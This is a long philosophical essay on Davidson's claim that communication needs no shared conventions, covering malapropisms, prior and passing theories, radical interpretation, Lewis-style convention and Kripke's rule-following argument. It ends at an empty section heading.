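Davidson wanted to keep the difference between what a speaker means and what her words mean, because nobody can explain irony or metaphor without it. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour means that the weather is awful, but a hearer who doesn't know what the words mean will miss the irony. This difference may seem to disappear if Mrs Malaprop's words mean what she intends them to mean, so Davidson separated literal meaning from conventional meaning. He thought the word "literal" had too many philosophical associations, so he used the term "first meaning" instead.

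Davidson defined first meaning by the order of a speaker's intentions. In an old story, the philosopher Diogenes is sunning himself when Alexander the Great visits, and he asks Alexander to stand out of the light. Diogenes intends Alexander to interpret his words as true if and only if Diogenes would like him to move. He intends this interpretation to get Alexander to move, and, we can suppose, he wants Alexander to move so that posterity will have a good anecdote. The first meaning is given by the earliest intention in this series that depends, in the way Grice described, on the hearer recognising it. Here, that is the intention about how Alexander will interpret the words. Diogenes' intention to leave an anecdote doesn't depend on Alexander recognising it.

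This is an order of means and ends, and a hearer may discover things in a different order. In one of his sonnets Shakespeare compares his friend to the "foison" of the year. A reader who doesn't know that "foison" meant harvest can't explain the comparison. The same poem puts the friend in "Grecian tires", and a reader may guess the picture first and then work out that "tires" means attire. In both cases the image depends on the word's first meaning.

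The first meaning is usually the one in a good dictionary. Lepore and Ludwig give an exception in *The Reality of Language*. Suppose someone hears Mrs Malaprop speak and then remarks, "And that's a nice derangement of words." The first meaning of the remark is that hers was a nice arrangement of words, and the speaker ironically means that it was not. The irony depends on "derangement" having the first meaning "arrangement", which no dictionary gives.

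A speaker can't give her words any first meaning she likes, however. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you", explains that "glory" means a nice knock-down argument, and tells Alice that his words mean whatever he chooses. In 1968 the philosopher Alfred MacKay accused his colleague Keith Donnellan of holding the same theory. Donnellan replied that nobody can intend to do something in a way he believes cannot work, so a speaker can only mean what he thinks his audience might understand. He added that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would know what he meant. Davidson agreed. Humpty Dumpty can't mean "a nice knock-down argument" by "glory" because he knows that Alice won't understand, and even tells her so, whereas Donnellan can because his readers have Humpty Dumpty fresh in their minds.

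What a speaker means can also differ from what her words mean without changing the meaning of the words. Jones, for example, says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a particular man who didn't kill Smith. Donnellan thought that Jones did refer to that man and might have said something true about him. Davidson agrees but insists that the words "Smith's murderer" still refer to whoever killed Smith. If the man Jones has in mind is insane and the real murderer is not, Jones has said something true by using a false sentence, as people do when they are ironic.

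### What speaker and hearer each bring

Davidson then sets out three plausible principles about first meaning in a language:

1. It is systematic. A competent person works out what a sentence means from its words and its structure, and so can understand sentences she has never heard.
2. It is shared. To communicate successfully and regularly, a speaker and hearer need the same method of interpreting the speaker's words.
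3. It is prepared. They learned this method before they began to talk, and it consists of conventions.

He keeps the first two, though he says they survive only "when understood in rather unusual ways", and rejects the third.

He calls a method of interpretation a theory because a hearer can understand any number of new sentences, and a theorist can describe this ability only with a theory that has a finite vocabulary and rules that can be applied repeatedly. He doesn't mean that hearers have such a theory in mind, and nobody has yet written down a satisfactory one for any natural language.

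The hearer's prior theory is how she is prepared to interpret a speaker before he says anything, and her passing theory is how she actually interprets him. The speaker's prior theory is what he believes the hearer's prior theory is, and his passing theory is the one he intends her to use. In the table, the hearer has never met Mrs Malaprop.

| | Mrs Malaprop | Her hearer |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior theory** | Believes the hearer is ready to take "a nice derangement of epitaphs" to mean a nice arrangement of epithets | Is ready to take it to mean a nice derangement of epitaphs |
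| **Clue** | Notices nothing odd | She is boasting about how she talks, so tombs make no sense; "derangement" sounds like "arrangement" and "epitaphs" like "epithets" |
| **Passing theory** | Intends the phrase to mean a nice arrangement of epithets | Takes it to mean a nice arrangement of epithets |

Only the hearer has to change her theory of what the words mean. Mrs Malaprop's prior and passing theories agree, because she supposes that everyone uses these words as she does. Donnellan's differ, because he knows that his readers would normally take "glory" to mean glory, and he intends them to take it differently this time. Both speakers are understood because the hearer ends up with the theory the speaker wanted her to use. Davidson concludes that people communicate successfully when their passing theories match, whatever their prior theories were.

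Dummett, who replied to the essay in the same year, pointed out that the definitions are asymmetric. The hearer's prior theory is about the speaker's words, while the speaker's seems to be about the hearer's theory. Lepore and Ludwig accept the asymmetry but deny that speakers need opinions about anyone's theory of meaning. On their reading, Mrs Malaprop's prior theory describes how she would talk if she wanted this hearer to understand her without adjusting.

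A hearer's prior theory includes whatever he already knows about the speaker, such as his character, his job and what he has said before, so it varies from one speaker to the next. After an evening with Mrs Malaprop, a hearer will expect "epitaph" to mean epithet when she says it, but to have its usual meaning when anyone else does. Even among people who know each other well, every birth, visitor and new nickname introduces a name that somebody's prior theory lacks.

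Even a way of interpreting one remark can reasonably be called a "theory", because when the hearer takes "epitaph" to mean epithet, the word has to do everything "epithet" normally does. If Mrs Malaprop adds that every epitaph in a letter was rude, and that "odious" was one of them, the hearer can conclude that she thought "odious" was rude. *Systematic Meaning and Linguistic Diversity* (1998) contains the objection that Davidson should have given up the first principle as well, because malapropisms, nicknames and slips of the tongue undermine the idea of a systematic theory of meaning. The example of the letter counts against this objection, at least where one word stands in for another. Garbled and unfinished sentences are harder for Davidson to explain, because a hearer may see what the speaker is getting at without working out what each word contributes.

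### "There is no such thing as a language"

Davidson goes through what Mrs Malaprop and her hearer know and finds nothing that could be English in the sense needed to explain how they understand each other. This challenges the common view that they do so because they both know English.

The passing theory can't be the shared language that makes communication possible. It covers a particular remark, including any nicknames and slips the hearer understood, and it is replaced at each unexpected turn in the conversation, so nobody could learn it in advance or would want to. People do have a prior theory before they talk, but Mrs Malaprop and her hearer communicate even though their prior theories differ.

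Davidson also considers a more general framework, made up of a basic grammar and a short list of words with their meanings. This would be too general to determine what Mrs Malaprop means by "epitaph", and people may not share it either. The linguist James McCawley described research by Haber in which an investigator gave people unfamiliar words and a task that required plurals. People who seemed to speak exactly the same dialect formed plurals by different rules. Davidson notes that others dispute this finding, and he doesn't base his argument on it.

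So two people understand each other through their ability to arrive at matching passing theories, which they did not learn in advance. They need not share what they did learn in advance. Davidson thinks that no strict rules govern how they arrive at these theories. They rely on "wit, luck, and wisdom", together with their own vocabulary and grammar and rules of thumb about the mistakes people tend to make. He compares this to inventing a scientific theory to fit new data, which nobody can reduce to a routine. He accepts that this leaves no boundary between knowing a language and knowing one's way around the world.

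Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", but he means a language as many philosophers and linguists have conceived of it. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, explains that a language in this sense would have to meet three conditions: a theorist could describe it completely with a finite theory, people would understand each other because they shared it, and they would have learned its conventions before they spoke. Davidson can therefore accept that Hungarian dictionaries exist and that someone who has studied Hungarian has learned something useful.

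Lepore and Ludwig read Davidson's denial in much the same way, and wonder whether any reasonably sophisticated philosopher or linguist ever believed in the kind of language he rejects. By 1994 Dummett was saying that he never had. He conceded that sharing a language in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication, and that Davidson was "right for the right reasons". But Davidson wasn't merely inventing an opponent, since he includes his own earlier descriptions of linguistic competence among those that malapropisms threaten. It is also easy to go from saying, harmlessly, that two people both speak English to thinking that this fully explains how they understood each other.

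Bar-On and Risjord, in *Is There Such a Thing as a Language?*, still find Davidson's conclusion especially puzzling from a leading theorist of language. He had argued for years that the way to explain meaning in a language was to construct a theory of truth for it. Ian Hacking, in another 1986 reply, asked what was left of this if there were no languages. Pietroski answers that such theories still have a subject, which is one person's linguistic ability as adapted to a particular conversation. Research on how adverbs or definite descriptions work is still worthwhile, because the piece of theory it produces may form part of a great many speakers' passing theories. But researchers shouldn't expect to join these pieces into a single thing, English, that explains why conversations succeed.

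### The soup latrine

Dummett held instead that speakers do share a public language, which each of them grasps imperfectly. On this view, Mrs Malaprop has made a mistake about English, and her hearer uses his knowledge of English to work out which word she should have chosen and gives that word its normal meaning. Bar-On and Risjord similarly suggested, in a passage that Pietroski quotes, that malapropisms might be intelligible only because people generally expect one another to keep to shared conventions.

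Lepore and Stone strengthen this objection with an example. Someone admires a fancy bowl and calls it a "soup latrine". The hearer can tell from the setting that she means some kind of vessel for soup, but not whether she means a bowl, an urn or a tureen. To settle on a tureen, he has to notice that "latrine" sounds like "tureen" and know what "tureen" means, so he seems to be relying on a convention for a word that nobody has said.

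Pietroski replies to Dummett that a hearer can correct Mrs Malaprop only if he has already understood her, so the correction can't explain how he understood her. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the hearer may use English to find the right word and its meaning in a single step. Pietroski argues more convincingly that Donnellan made no mistake when he wrote "glory", so there was nothing to repair, and that Dummett must explain how a community could establish the conventions of its language when none of its members knows that language perfectly.

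A defender of Davidson can also distinguish how a hearer finds out what a speaker means from what makes it true that she means it. Suppose the woman admiring the bowl is your aunt, who has always said "terrine" for tureen. You would hear "latrine" as a slip for "terrine" and still understand her to mean a tureen, because you know how she talks. Her meaning depends on the vocabulary she was drawing on. With a stranger, the best guess is usually that this vocabulary is standard English, so the hearer uses the convention as evidence.

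The aunt's mistake differs in kind from Mrs Malaprop's. If you asked the aunt whether she had really said "latrine", she would blush and correct herself, whereas Mrs Malaprop would see nothing to correct. This suggests that the aunt failed to say what she meant, not that "latrine" briefly meant tureen. Some followers of Grice treat such slips this way. If they are right, slips are no evidence about first meaning, and Davidson has to rely on people who, like Mrs Malaprop or Donnellan, utter exactly the word they intended.

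How we describe those cases depends partly on how we use the word "literal". Dummett identified first meaning with dictionary meaning, at least for someone who intends to speak the language that the dictionary describes. Lepore and Ludwig regard this as a verbal quibble, because we would still need another name for the meaning that irony and metaphor build on. But the dispute is slightly more than verbal, because Mrs Malaprop has two intentions that conflict without her knowing it. She wants her hearer to think of epithets, and presumably she also wants to speak good English. Davidson goes by the first intention and Dummett by the second. Davidson's choice is the right one for explaining how her hearer understood her, since a hearer who went by the second would take her to mean epitaphs.

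### Is it ever enough to know the conventions?

Davidson holds that knowing the conventional meanings of someone's words is not enough to understand them. Lepore and Ludwig distinguish two readings of this claim. On the weak reading, such knowledge doesn't guarantee understanding, because people sometimes use words in other ways. On the strong reading, a hearer always needs some further knowledge, even when the speaker does nothing unusual.

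The weak claim is plainly true, because a listener who supplies the word a speaker should have used has understood him despite the conventional meaning of what he said. Ambiguous words also support it. By convention, "She went to the bank" can be about money or a river, and the hearer has to choose between them by other means. Harris, in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*, lists four phenomena that pose problems for anyone who grounds communication in convention: ambiguity, indirect communication, communication by wholly unconventional means, and how people acquire conventions. He is replying to a book by Lepore and Stone, who argue that conventions cover far more than philosophers had thought and that the rest isn't really communication.

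The strong claim is harder to judge. Lepore and Ludwig imagine a competent, dull and responsible speaker of English who never misuses a word. Even to understand this speaker when he says that the shop is shut, his hearer needs to know more than what the words conventionally mean. She must also believe, with some justification, that he is using them in the normal way, and she can't learn that from the conventions themselves. Pietroski accepts the strong claim for a similar reason. He thinks that leaving a prior theory unchanged is as much a decision as changing it, although the hearer usually decides without noticing.

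For Lepore and Ludwig, whether conventions are sufficient for understanding depends on what "sufficient" means. If the claim is that hearers always have to revise their first interpretation, it is false. If it is only that hearers need some reason to trust that interpretation, it is true, but only because people make mistakes. Similarly, a railway timetable can't tell you when your train will come unless you also believe that the trains are running, but it still helps explain how passengers catch trains. So the strong claim supports Davidson less than it seems to. The weak one is enough to refute the view he was attacking, but it is compatible with hearers relying mainly on conventions in most conversations.

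Lepore and Ludwig also think that what a person knows when she knows a public language is how to interpret a member of her community about whom she has no special information. She starts from this with each new acquaintance and departs from it as she learns his quirks. Two people share a language to the extent that their theories of interpretation overlap. Davidson had denied that we ever expect people to interpret us "in the abstract", arguing that we always have some particular hearer in mind. But he also admitted that with a stranger, such as the taxi driver, we can often do no better than assume standard usage, and this seems to be enough to support Lepore and Ludwig's account.

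### Conventions made on the spot

Davidson uses innovation as evidence against convention. Armstrong objects that this relies on a mistaken assumption about how conventions change, which Lewis's account explicitly denies. If a convention can begin with a single use, as Armstrong held about the dog called Mupsy, then Donnellan's "glory" may start a convention rather than be an exception to one.

Lepore and Ludwig likewise deny that a convention needs a history. Countries can agree on how to treat prisoners of war before any of them is at war, and people could have conventions for meeting extraterrestrials who never arrive. They therefore revise Lewis's definition so that people can have a convention to follow a rule before they have had occasion to follow it. In this sense, a speaker and hearer who settle on the same passing theory do share conventions, perhaps for less than a minute. On this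 view, language requires conventions, but people don't need to share them beforehand.

Mutual expectations explain Donnellan's use of "glory" well, because his readers know that he is using the word in a new way and that he expects them to recognise this. They explain Mrs Malaprop's use of "epitaph" less well, because she and her hearer rely on different beliefs about the word, like the two people in Bennett's example of "connive".

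Even in Donnellan's case, the new convention can't explain how his readers understood him the first time, any more than the one about the dog's name could. So Armstrong and Lepore and Ludwig give convention a role in conversation without restoring Davidson's third principle. Still, if Donnellan had written "glory" again on the next page, his readers would have had a precedent. Davidson ends his essay by recommending that we stop trying to illuminate communication by appeal to conventions. That seems too sweeping if a convention one page old can make the next sentence easier to understand.

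### The eavesdropper

Davidson's examples all concern people addressing each other, or a writer addressing his readers. In *Overhearing uninterpreted sounds*, Lazurca asks how Davidson's account would apply to someone listening in. In one example, Jane overhears Jack and Jill talking about a party to which John didn't invite Jill. Jack says this is "auspicious" and Jill says she found it "ambitious", and they both mean "suspicious". Jane would probably understand them, because the rest of their words are ordinary English. But Davidson holds that people don't need to share any words to communicate, so Lazurca argues that Davidson's account ought to work for Jane even if she shares none with either of them.

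Jill has an advantage over Jane because she knows what she herself means by "ambitious". Once she realises that Jack uses "auspicious" in the same way, she knows what he means too. Jane can discover that the two words match, but Lazurca argues that observation could never show her that they mean "suspicious". Jack also chose his words to suit what he expects of Jill, and he has no expectations about Jane. Lazurca concludes that Davidson can't explain how people understand conversations they take no part in, unless they share prior theories after all.

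This is too strong as it stands. The radical interpreter who studied Kurt also began with no shared words, and she worked out that "Es regnet" means it is raining by observing when he would accept the sentence. Jane can see the rain too, but a missing invitation is much harder to see, and she can't try out a sentence on Jack to find out whether he accepts it. The example does show how much Davidson's speakers gain from questioning and correcting each other. People follow radio plays and other passengers' arguments on trains without this help, and the obvious explanation is that their prior theories were already much like the speakers'.

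### How much can go wrong at once?

According to a further objection, a speaker can break any particular convention and still be understood because she follows most of the others. When Mrs Malaprop says "epitaphs", she keeps to English word order, uses the ordinary plural ending and utters a declarative sentence. Her hearer also recognises that she is boasting, not asking a question or giving an order. On this view, to understand someone is to recognise the act she is performing as well as the meaning of her words, and people rely on many conventions to do so.

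Bar-On and Risjord, like Abreu, make a narrower version of this objection, that a hearer needs the ordinary words around an odd one to understand it. Pietroski answers by supposing that Humpty Dumpty had said "Ouch! Go away!" where Carroll has him say "There's glory for you". Donnellan could then have ended his reply to MacKay with "Ouch! Go away!", and according to Davidson those words would have literally meant that there was a nice knock-down argument. No word would have had its usual meaning, and an exclamation and an order would together have made an assertion.

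So a speaker can depart from convention for a whole sentence, and Bar-On and Risjord were wrong to look for the remaining conventions inside it, though they could have looked in the sentences around it. Donnellan's readers would have understood "Ouch! Go away!" only because he had first discussed Humpty Dumpty in ordinary English, and because Humpty Dumpty explains himself to Alice in ordinary English too. Davidson's examples support his claim that an ingenious or ignorant speaker can put any word or construction to a new use. But like his earlier examples, they don't show whether people could do without all their conventions at once. To find out, one would have to start with two people who share no words.

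## Could two people who share no language understand each other?

In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson imagines a world with only two speakers, one of English and one of Sherpa. He thinks they could understand each other even if neither ever used the other's words. Many immigrant families talk rather like this, with a grandmother speaking one language and her grandchild answering in another.

Davidson returned to the idea in "The Social Aspect of Language" (1994), part of his long argument with Dummett. He says that to mean something by her words, a speaker must by and large follow a practice of her own that other people can understand. But he sees "no fundamental reason why practices must be shared" (quoted in Simpson 2003, *Interpretation and Skill*).

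The grandmother and grandchild have had years to get used to each other's language. Davidson needs two people who start with nothing, and he can find them by letting radical interpretation run in both directions. Suppose that the interpreter who worked out Kurt's "Es regnet" is called Ruth, that she speaks only English, and that Kurt knows no English. He studies her while she studies him. After some months each can follow what the other says, although Ruth still speaks only English and Kurt only German. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

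1. Two people communicate when each interprets the other's words as the speaker intends.
2. Ruth can interpret Kurt's words as he intends without using them herself, and he can do the same with hers.
3. Each can learn to do this by radical interpretation, which starts with no shared words and no agreement.
4. Radical interpretation requires each of them to speak consistently, but it doesn't require them to speak alike.
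5. So Ruth and Kurt can communicate without sharing a convention.
6. If two people can communicate without sharing a convention, conventions are not necessary for communication.

This conclusion can mean that people can communicate without a convention on a particular occasion, that they could use a whole language without conventions, or that they could do so even with limited time and memory. These claims need different evidence, but people often treat them as one.

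The examples of Mrs Malaprop and Donnellan are enough to establish the claim about particular occasions. Even Abreu, who defends convention, accepts that people often improvise an expression's meaning. But in "Communication and Convention", Davidson asked more broadly whether people could communicate by language without convention, and he answered yes without limiting the answer to odd remarks.

### Two vocabularies

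Dummett thought that speakers like Ruth and Kurt would share a language. If Ruth can interpret Kurt's words, she could presumably use them herself, so both know English and German, whichever they choose to speak. Davidson had already considered two people whose vocal cords differ so much that neither can make the other's sounds, and he knew of no argument that they couldn't communicate. Lepore and Ludwig also point out that someone who can hear but can't speak may understand a language well.

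They think Dummett missed the real issue, which is whether two people must know in advance which conventions govern each other's words. A Mandarin speaker and a French speaker who have each studied the other's language already know these conventions, even if each uses only their own language when they talk.

Two groups can even have separate vocabularies by convention. Lepore and Ludwig mention that Japanese men and women traditionally use different forms of certain particles and pronouns, and they imagine a community where men and women have no words in common. People there would still know what to expect from each other. Lewis's definition can cover this case, as it covers the dropped phone call. The regularity is that women mean certain things by their words and men take them to mean those things, and vice versa.

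Ruth and Kurt use different words, which shows only that people needn't speak alike to understand each other. The case against convention has to rest on their having started with no shared conventions.

### What Ruth and Kurt end up with

Davidson says that radical interpretation is common, and Abreu thinks this can be taken in two ways. If it means working out an unfamiliar word in a language one mostly knows, the hearer is relying on conventions she already has. If it means starting from scratch, Abreu claims that she and the speaker are making a convention, and he supports this by going through Lewis's conditions for a convention one at a time. The table applies his reasoning to Kurt's use of "Es regnet" to tell Ruth that it is raining.

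| Lewis's condition | On the first Saturday | Some weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the regularity | Only Kurt does, while Ruth is guessing | Kurt means that it is raining, and Ruth takes him to mean that |
| Each expects the other to follow it | Neither has grounds to | Both do |
| Each has reason to follow it because the other does | Not yet | Ruth wants to understand Kurt, and he wants her to |
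| Both want it to continue | Not yet | Both do, because they want to talk |
| Another regularity would have served as well | Yes, as other languages show | Yes |
| All this is common knowledge | No | Each can work out that the other knows it |

Ruth follows the regularity even if she never says "Es regnet" herself, because she only has to take Kurt's words in the right way. So step 4 is true, but step 5 doesn't follow from it, because Ruth and Kurt can share a convention about his words even if only he uses them.

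Common knowledge is the hardest condition to establish, because it isn't obvious that Kurt must know that Ruth understands him. Abreu argues that he must, based on Davidson's reply to Humpty Dumpty that a speaker can't mean something by his words unless he believes his hearer will take them that way. So if Kurt is telling Ruth that it's raining, he must expect her to understand. Both are openly trying to communicate, so each can work out that the other knows this, and so on.

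One might object that Kurt says "Es regnet" because his neighbours do, or out of habit, and would go on saying it if Ruth went home. He would then be like the man who keeps his keys in his left pocket, who follows no convention. Abreu replies that the best explanation of a speaker's consistency is that he hopes his hearer will come to understand him. It is doubtful that this explains why Kurt speaks German at all, but it is a more convincing explanation of what he says to Ruth. If he learned that she took "Es regnet" to mean it was snowing, and he couldn't correct her, he would presumably find another way to tell her about the rain.

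Davidson's account of evidence also makes it hard for him to do without repetition. Ruth's theory has to tell her what Kurt's sentences would mean on other occasions, including some that never arise. If he used each sentence only once, or changed its meaning every time, she would have nothing to check her guesses against. So before Ruth can be confident that she understands Kurt, she has to know of an arbitrary regularity in his speech and expect him to keep to it. Davidson's own premises therefore require something close to a convention.

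Davidson could still reply that understanding comes before convention. On the first Saturday, Kurt might hold his palm out to the rain, look at Ruth and say "Es regnet". She might guess correctly what he means, and his gesture would give him some reason to expect her to. They would then have communicated before either had a precedent to follow.

Whether this counts as understanding depends on whether understanding requires knowledge. Lepore and Ludwig discuss a similar case, in which someone with no apparent connection to your speech community says something that sounds like English. You interpret it as English and turn out to be right. They say you didn't know what he meant until his later reactions confirmed it, because a correct guess isn't knowledge. By this standard, Ruth doesn't yet know what Kurt means. But it seems too strict to say that they haven't communicated at all, since his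 clue led her to take his words as he intended. Lewis's account of convention also depends on early successes like this one.

A language needs more than a few remarks about the weather. Ruth will also want to talk about last week's rain, and about what they would do if it rained tomorrow. Kurt can't explain the words for these things by holding out his hand. She has to learn them from how they combine with words she has already worked out, and by then she and Kurt have conventions for those earlier words. So radical interpretation shows that people can begin to understand each other without conventions, but not that they could build a whole language without them.

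The philosopher Kathrin Glüer agrees that a radically interpretable speaker has to be fairly regular. But she sees no deep conflict between this and Davidson's view of convention, partly because she regards radical interpretation as a limiting case. Abreu replies that more ordinary cases won't help Davidson, since they depend even more on existing conventions.

Davidson could also say that conventions accompany language without explaining it. He concludes that convention doesn't help to explain "what is basic to linguistic communication", which could be true even if every pair of speakers ended up with conventions. On this view, Ruth understands Kurt because she knows how he uses his words, and their convention is only a result of this. That seems right about the first words she learns. It becomes less plausible later, because Kurt will start to choose his words based on what he knows Ruth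 has already learned, and their earlier conventions will then help to explain why she understands his later words.

### What gods could do

Lepore and Ludwig distinguish what is possible in principle from what people can actually do. On the first, they ask whether an interpreter with unlimited knowledge and intelligence could understand a stranger without knowing how anyone had used his words before. They answer that she could, if Davidson is right that a speaker's dispositions to use certain words in certain circumstances fix what he means. Anyone who knew all of these dispositions would know everything she needed to interpret him.

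They illustrate this with two gods, each of whom knows all of the other's dispositions and knows that the other knows his. These gods could talk without relying on any past use of their words. They might still have news for each other, because one god can know what the other would say if he saw rain without knowing whether he has seen any. On the revised definition that Lepore and Ludwig prefer, which doesn't require past behaviour, even the gods share conventions while they are talking, though they don't need any beforehand.

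People can't do what the gods do, because we find out how someone is disposed to use words either by observing him for a while or by learning how his community speaks. Lepore and Ludwig add that a complete physical description of him and a correct theory of physics wouldn't help, because nobody could carry out the calculation. They can just about imagine two speakers whose words keep changing together until none has a stable meaning, but they think this is beyond human powers and that even these speakers would have had to start from public conventions.

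Field linguists learn languages entirely unknown to them. Lepore and Ludwig argue that they do it by working out the regularities in how their subjects use words, and so learn the community's conventions. Their success therefore doesn't show that people can manage without conventions. Lepore and Ludwig conclude that people need to know some conventions to communicate, although communication as such doesn't require it.

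Davidson agreed that in practice we can't do without conventions, but he thought this irrelevant to the theoretical question. He called them a crutch that we could throw away "under optimum conditions for communication". Abreu asks what these conditions would be. They might include plenty of time, or a very clever and lucky interpreter, but surely not omniscience or telepathy. If the question is what two limited creatures need to understand each other, we can't set aside their limits as a practical detail.

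Lepore and Ludwig make a similar point by comparing conventions to the senses. An omniscient being could know about the world without eyes or ears, but a philosopher who left the senses out would give a poor account of human knowledge. In the same way, they think anyone who wants to understand how people communicate has to start from shared conventions and treat personal habits of speech as departures from them. Davidson starts instead with the idiolect, the language of one person at one time, and thinks people share a language when their idiolects overlap.

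The example of the gods supports Davidson less than it seems to. Lepore and Ludwig's conclusion about the gods assumes that a speaker's dispositions fix what he means, so it can't be used to defend that view. Abreu adds that the argument replaces the limited human hearer with an unlimited one and assumes that the speaker's dispositions would stay the same. But people speak as they do because they want to be understood, and he argues that they expect this only because of conventions they already have or hope to establish. So even if the gods can do without prior conventions, it doesn't follow that what human speakers mean is independent of convention.

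### A ship full of languages

Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, replaces Davidson's two speakers with a shipload of pirates. Each pirate speaks a language that nobody else speaks, perhaps a variant of English, Chinese or Arabic, and can work out the conditions under which the others' sentences are true. Gauker thinks this picture of communication is untenable.

One of his reasons is that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on other people. Putnam could mean elms by "elm" because he could rely on people who could tell an elm from a beech. He called this the division of linguistic labour. A pirate whose word for elms nobody else uses seems to have nobody to rely on. As Gauker notes, Davidson held in "Thought and Talk" that only members of a speech community can have beliefs, but he required only that they be able to interpret one another, not that they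 speak the same language.

Davidson could reply that relying on an expert doesn't require using the expert's words. If the ship's carpenter knows about trees, another pirate can intend his own word to apply to whatever trees the carpenter's word applies to, and he can let the others know this. He still needs to understand the carpenter well enough to learn from him.

Gauker also doubts that we can always state in one language what the sentences of another mean. If Kurt says that praying before meals is his family's "Gewohnheit", he may mean that it is a habit or that it is a custom, and Ruth has to decide which English word fits better. She will probably do so by comparing it with other uses she has heard, without applying any precise rule. This is a problem for Davidson's claim that a formal theory of truth could describe what she knows, but less of a problem for his claim that she can understand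 Kurt, since people who learn German cope with the word in much the same way.

Gauker mainly objects that Davidson never explains basic linguistic communication, by which Gauker means one person telling another about their surroundings in a way that helps them achieve their goals. Suppose a tourist asks Gauker the way to St Peter's church, and he tells her to go to the end of the street and turn left at the crucifix. He answers without thinking about her intentions, and she follows his directions without wondering what his words mean. According to Gauker, Davidson overlooks such exchanges because he assumes that languages are not essentially shared. If no two people need to speak the same language, every hearer has to interpret every speaker, and for Davidson this means applying a theory of meaning.

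Davidson replies, in a passage Simpson quotes, that people only "speak and understand in accord with a theory". This answers the charge that he credits tourists with absurd feats of reasoning, but it doesn't explain how the tourist gets from Gauker's words to the church. Gauker suggests that words guide the mental images people use to solve practical problems, without anyone having to think about meanings. Whether or not that is correct, he is right that Davidson says little about how ordinary understanding works.

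It is less clear that the belief in unshared languages is to blame. If the tourist had asked in English and Gauker had answered in German, the conversation would have gone just as easily, provided each was used to hearing the other's language. They need practice in understanding each other's words, which they could get without ever using the same ones.

Simpson thinks Davidson's speakers must also share practices. Two people may both notice a table and react to it in similar ways, but to talk about tables they also need to know what people do with them. He argues that children pick up this knowledge through training and correction, and that it is a skill rather than a set of rules. On his view, people can therefore share practices without sharing a language in the sense Davidson rejects. Ruth and Kurt share many such practices, since both carry umbrellas and go indoors when it rains. If Kurt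 had never sheltered from anything, Ruth could still have learned "Es regnet" by watching the weather, but his word for a roof would have been much harder to learn.

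## If meaning needs a right and a wrong use, must a community supply them?

When Kurt heard his neighbour's hose against the window and said "Es regnet", he was wrong, although he was sure it was raining. If the sentence were true whenever he felt like saying it, he could never be wrong, but Ruth would learn nothing about the weather from hearing it. The same goes for single words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes a speaker who applies "table" to tables now, to chairs a minute later, and then to apples, lions and the sky. Nobody could say what she means by the word, because no use of it would count as wrong. But if "green" means green, it is correct for green things and incorrect for everything else, however sure the speaker feels.

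Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher whose later work started this debate, imagined explorers in a country where the people seem to talk as they go about their business. If someone gags one of these people, their activities fall into confusion, as ours would. But the explorers find no regular connection between the sounds and the people's actions, so they can't learn the language. Wittgenstein thought the sounds had too little regularity to count as a language.

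Meaning seems to require that a speaker keep using a word in the same way. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke argues that it is very hard to say what "the same way" is.

### Plus and quus

Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it, but philosophers still discuss it. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen introduces a collection of recent work with the same simple addition problem that Kripke used.

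Suppose Ruth has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. Perhaps, he says, she has always meant quus, a function that gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Question | If "+" means plus | If "+" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| **12 + 10** | 22 | 22 |
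| **30 + 45** | 75 | 75 |
| **68 + 57** | 125 | 5 |

Every answer Ruth has ever given fits both columns.

The sceptic asks whether Ruth's word "plus" stood for addition. He accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, whatever anyone means by "plus", and that she can recall every sum she has done. He also admits that his suggestion that she meant quus is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Ruth must make it false, and he invites her to produce one, whether about her behaviour, her thoughts or her brain. The fact must settle that she meant plus and not quus, and it must show why she *ought* to answer 125, rather than why she will.

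This resembles Sugden's problem about the five rainy Fridays, where "go to Luigi's" and "go to Luigi's when it rains" fitted the past equally well. But A and B had to continue the pattern in the same way as each other, whereas Ruth has only herself to agree with. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. Everything Kurt has said so far would fit if "Es regnet" meant "it is raining" before the year 2100 and "it is snowing" afterwards. And if no fact settles what Ruth meant yesterday, the same is true of what she means today.

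Calling addition the simpler, more sensible hypothesis doesn't answer the sceptic. Simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic wants to know what the fact is.

### A rule in the head

Ruth may protest that she learned a method, not a list of sums. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. Heaps of 68 and 57 give 125.

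The sceptic now asks what Ruth meant by "count". So far she has only counted heaps made by combining two heaps of fewer than 57 marbles each. Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She could explain "count" by some further rule, but he can reinterpret the words of that rule too. A mental picture doesn't help either, because if Ruth pictures a green patch, she still has to know which new objects match it.

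Wittgenstein wrote that any interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Ludwig, in *Davidson and Wittgenstein*, explains that by "interpretation" Wittgenstein meant replacing one wording of a rule with another. A new wording helps only if it already means something, so it presupposes what it was meant to settle. Ludwig reads Wittgenstein as arguing that people must have a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do, not as arguing that rules settle nothing.

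Ruth could also say that meaning plus is a state of mind unlike any other and isn't made up of anything else. Kripke thought this reply might be irrefutable, but he called it desperate. Such a state would have to fit into a finite mind yet cover infinitely many sums that Ruth has never thought about.

Ludwig thinks that Kripke gives up on facts about meaning too quickly. Kripke's argument assumes that these facts must consist of other facts that don't already involve meaning or thought. Ludwig says that if no such facts turn up, we should conclude that meaning can't be reduced to anything else, since we evidently understand Kripke's argument. This seems a fair reply to the claim that nobody means anything, but it leaves open whether Ruth could mean plus on her own or only in relation to other people.

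### What Ruth would have said

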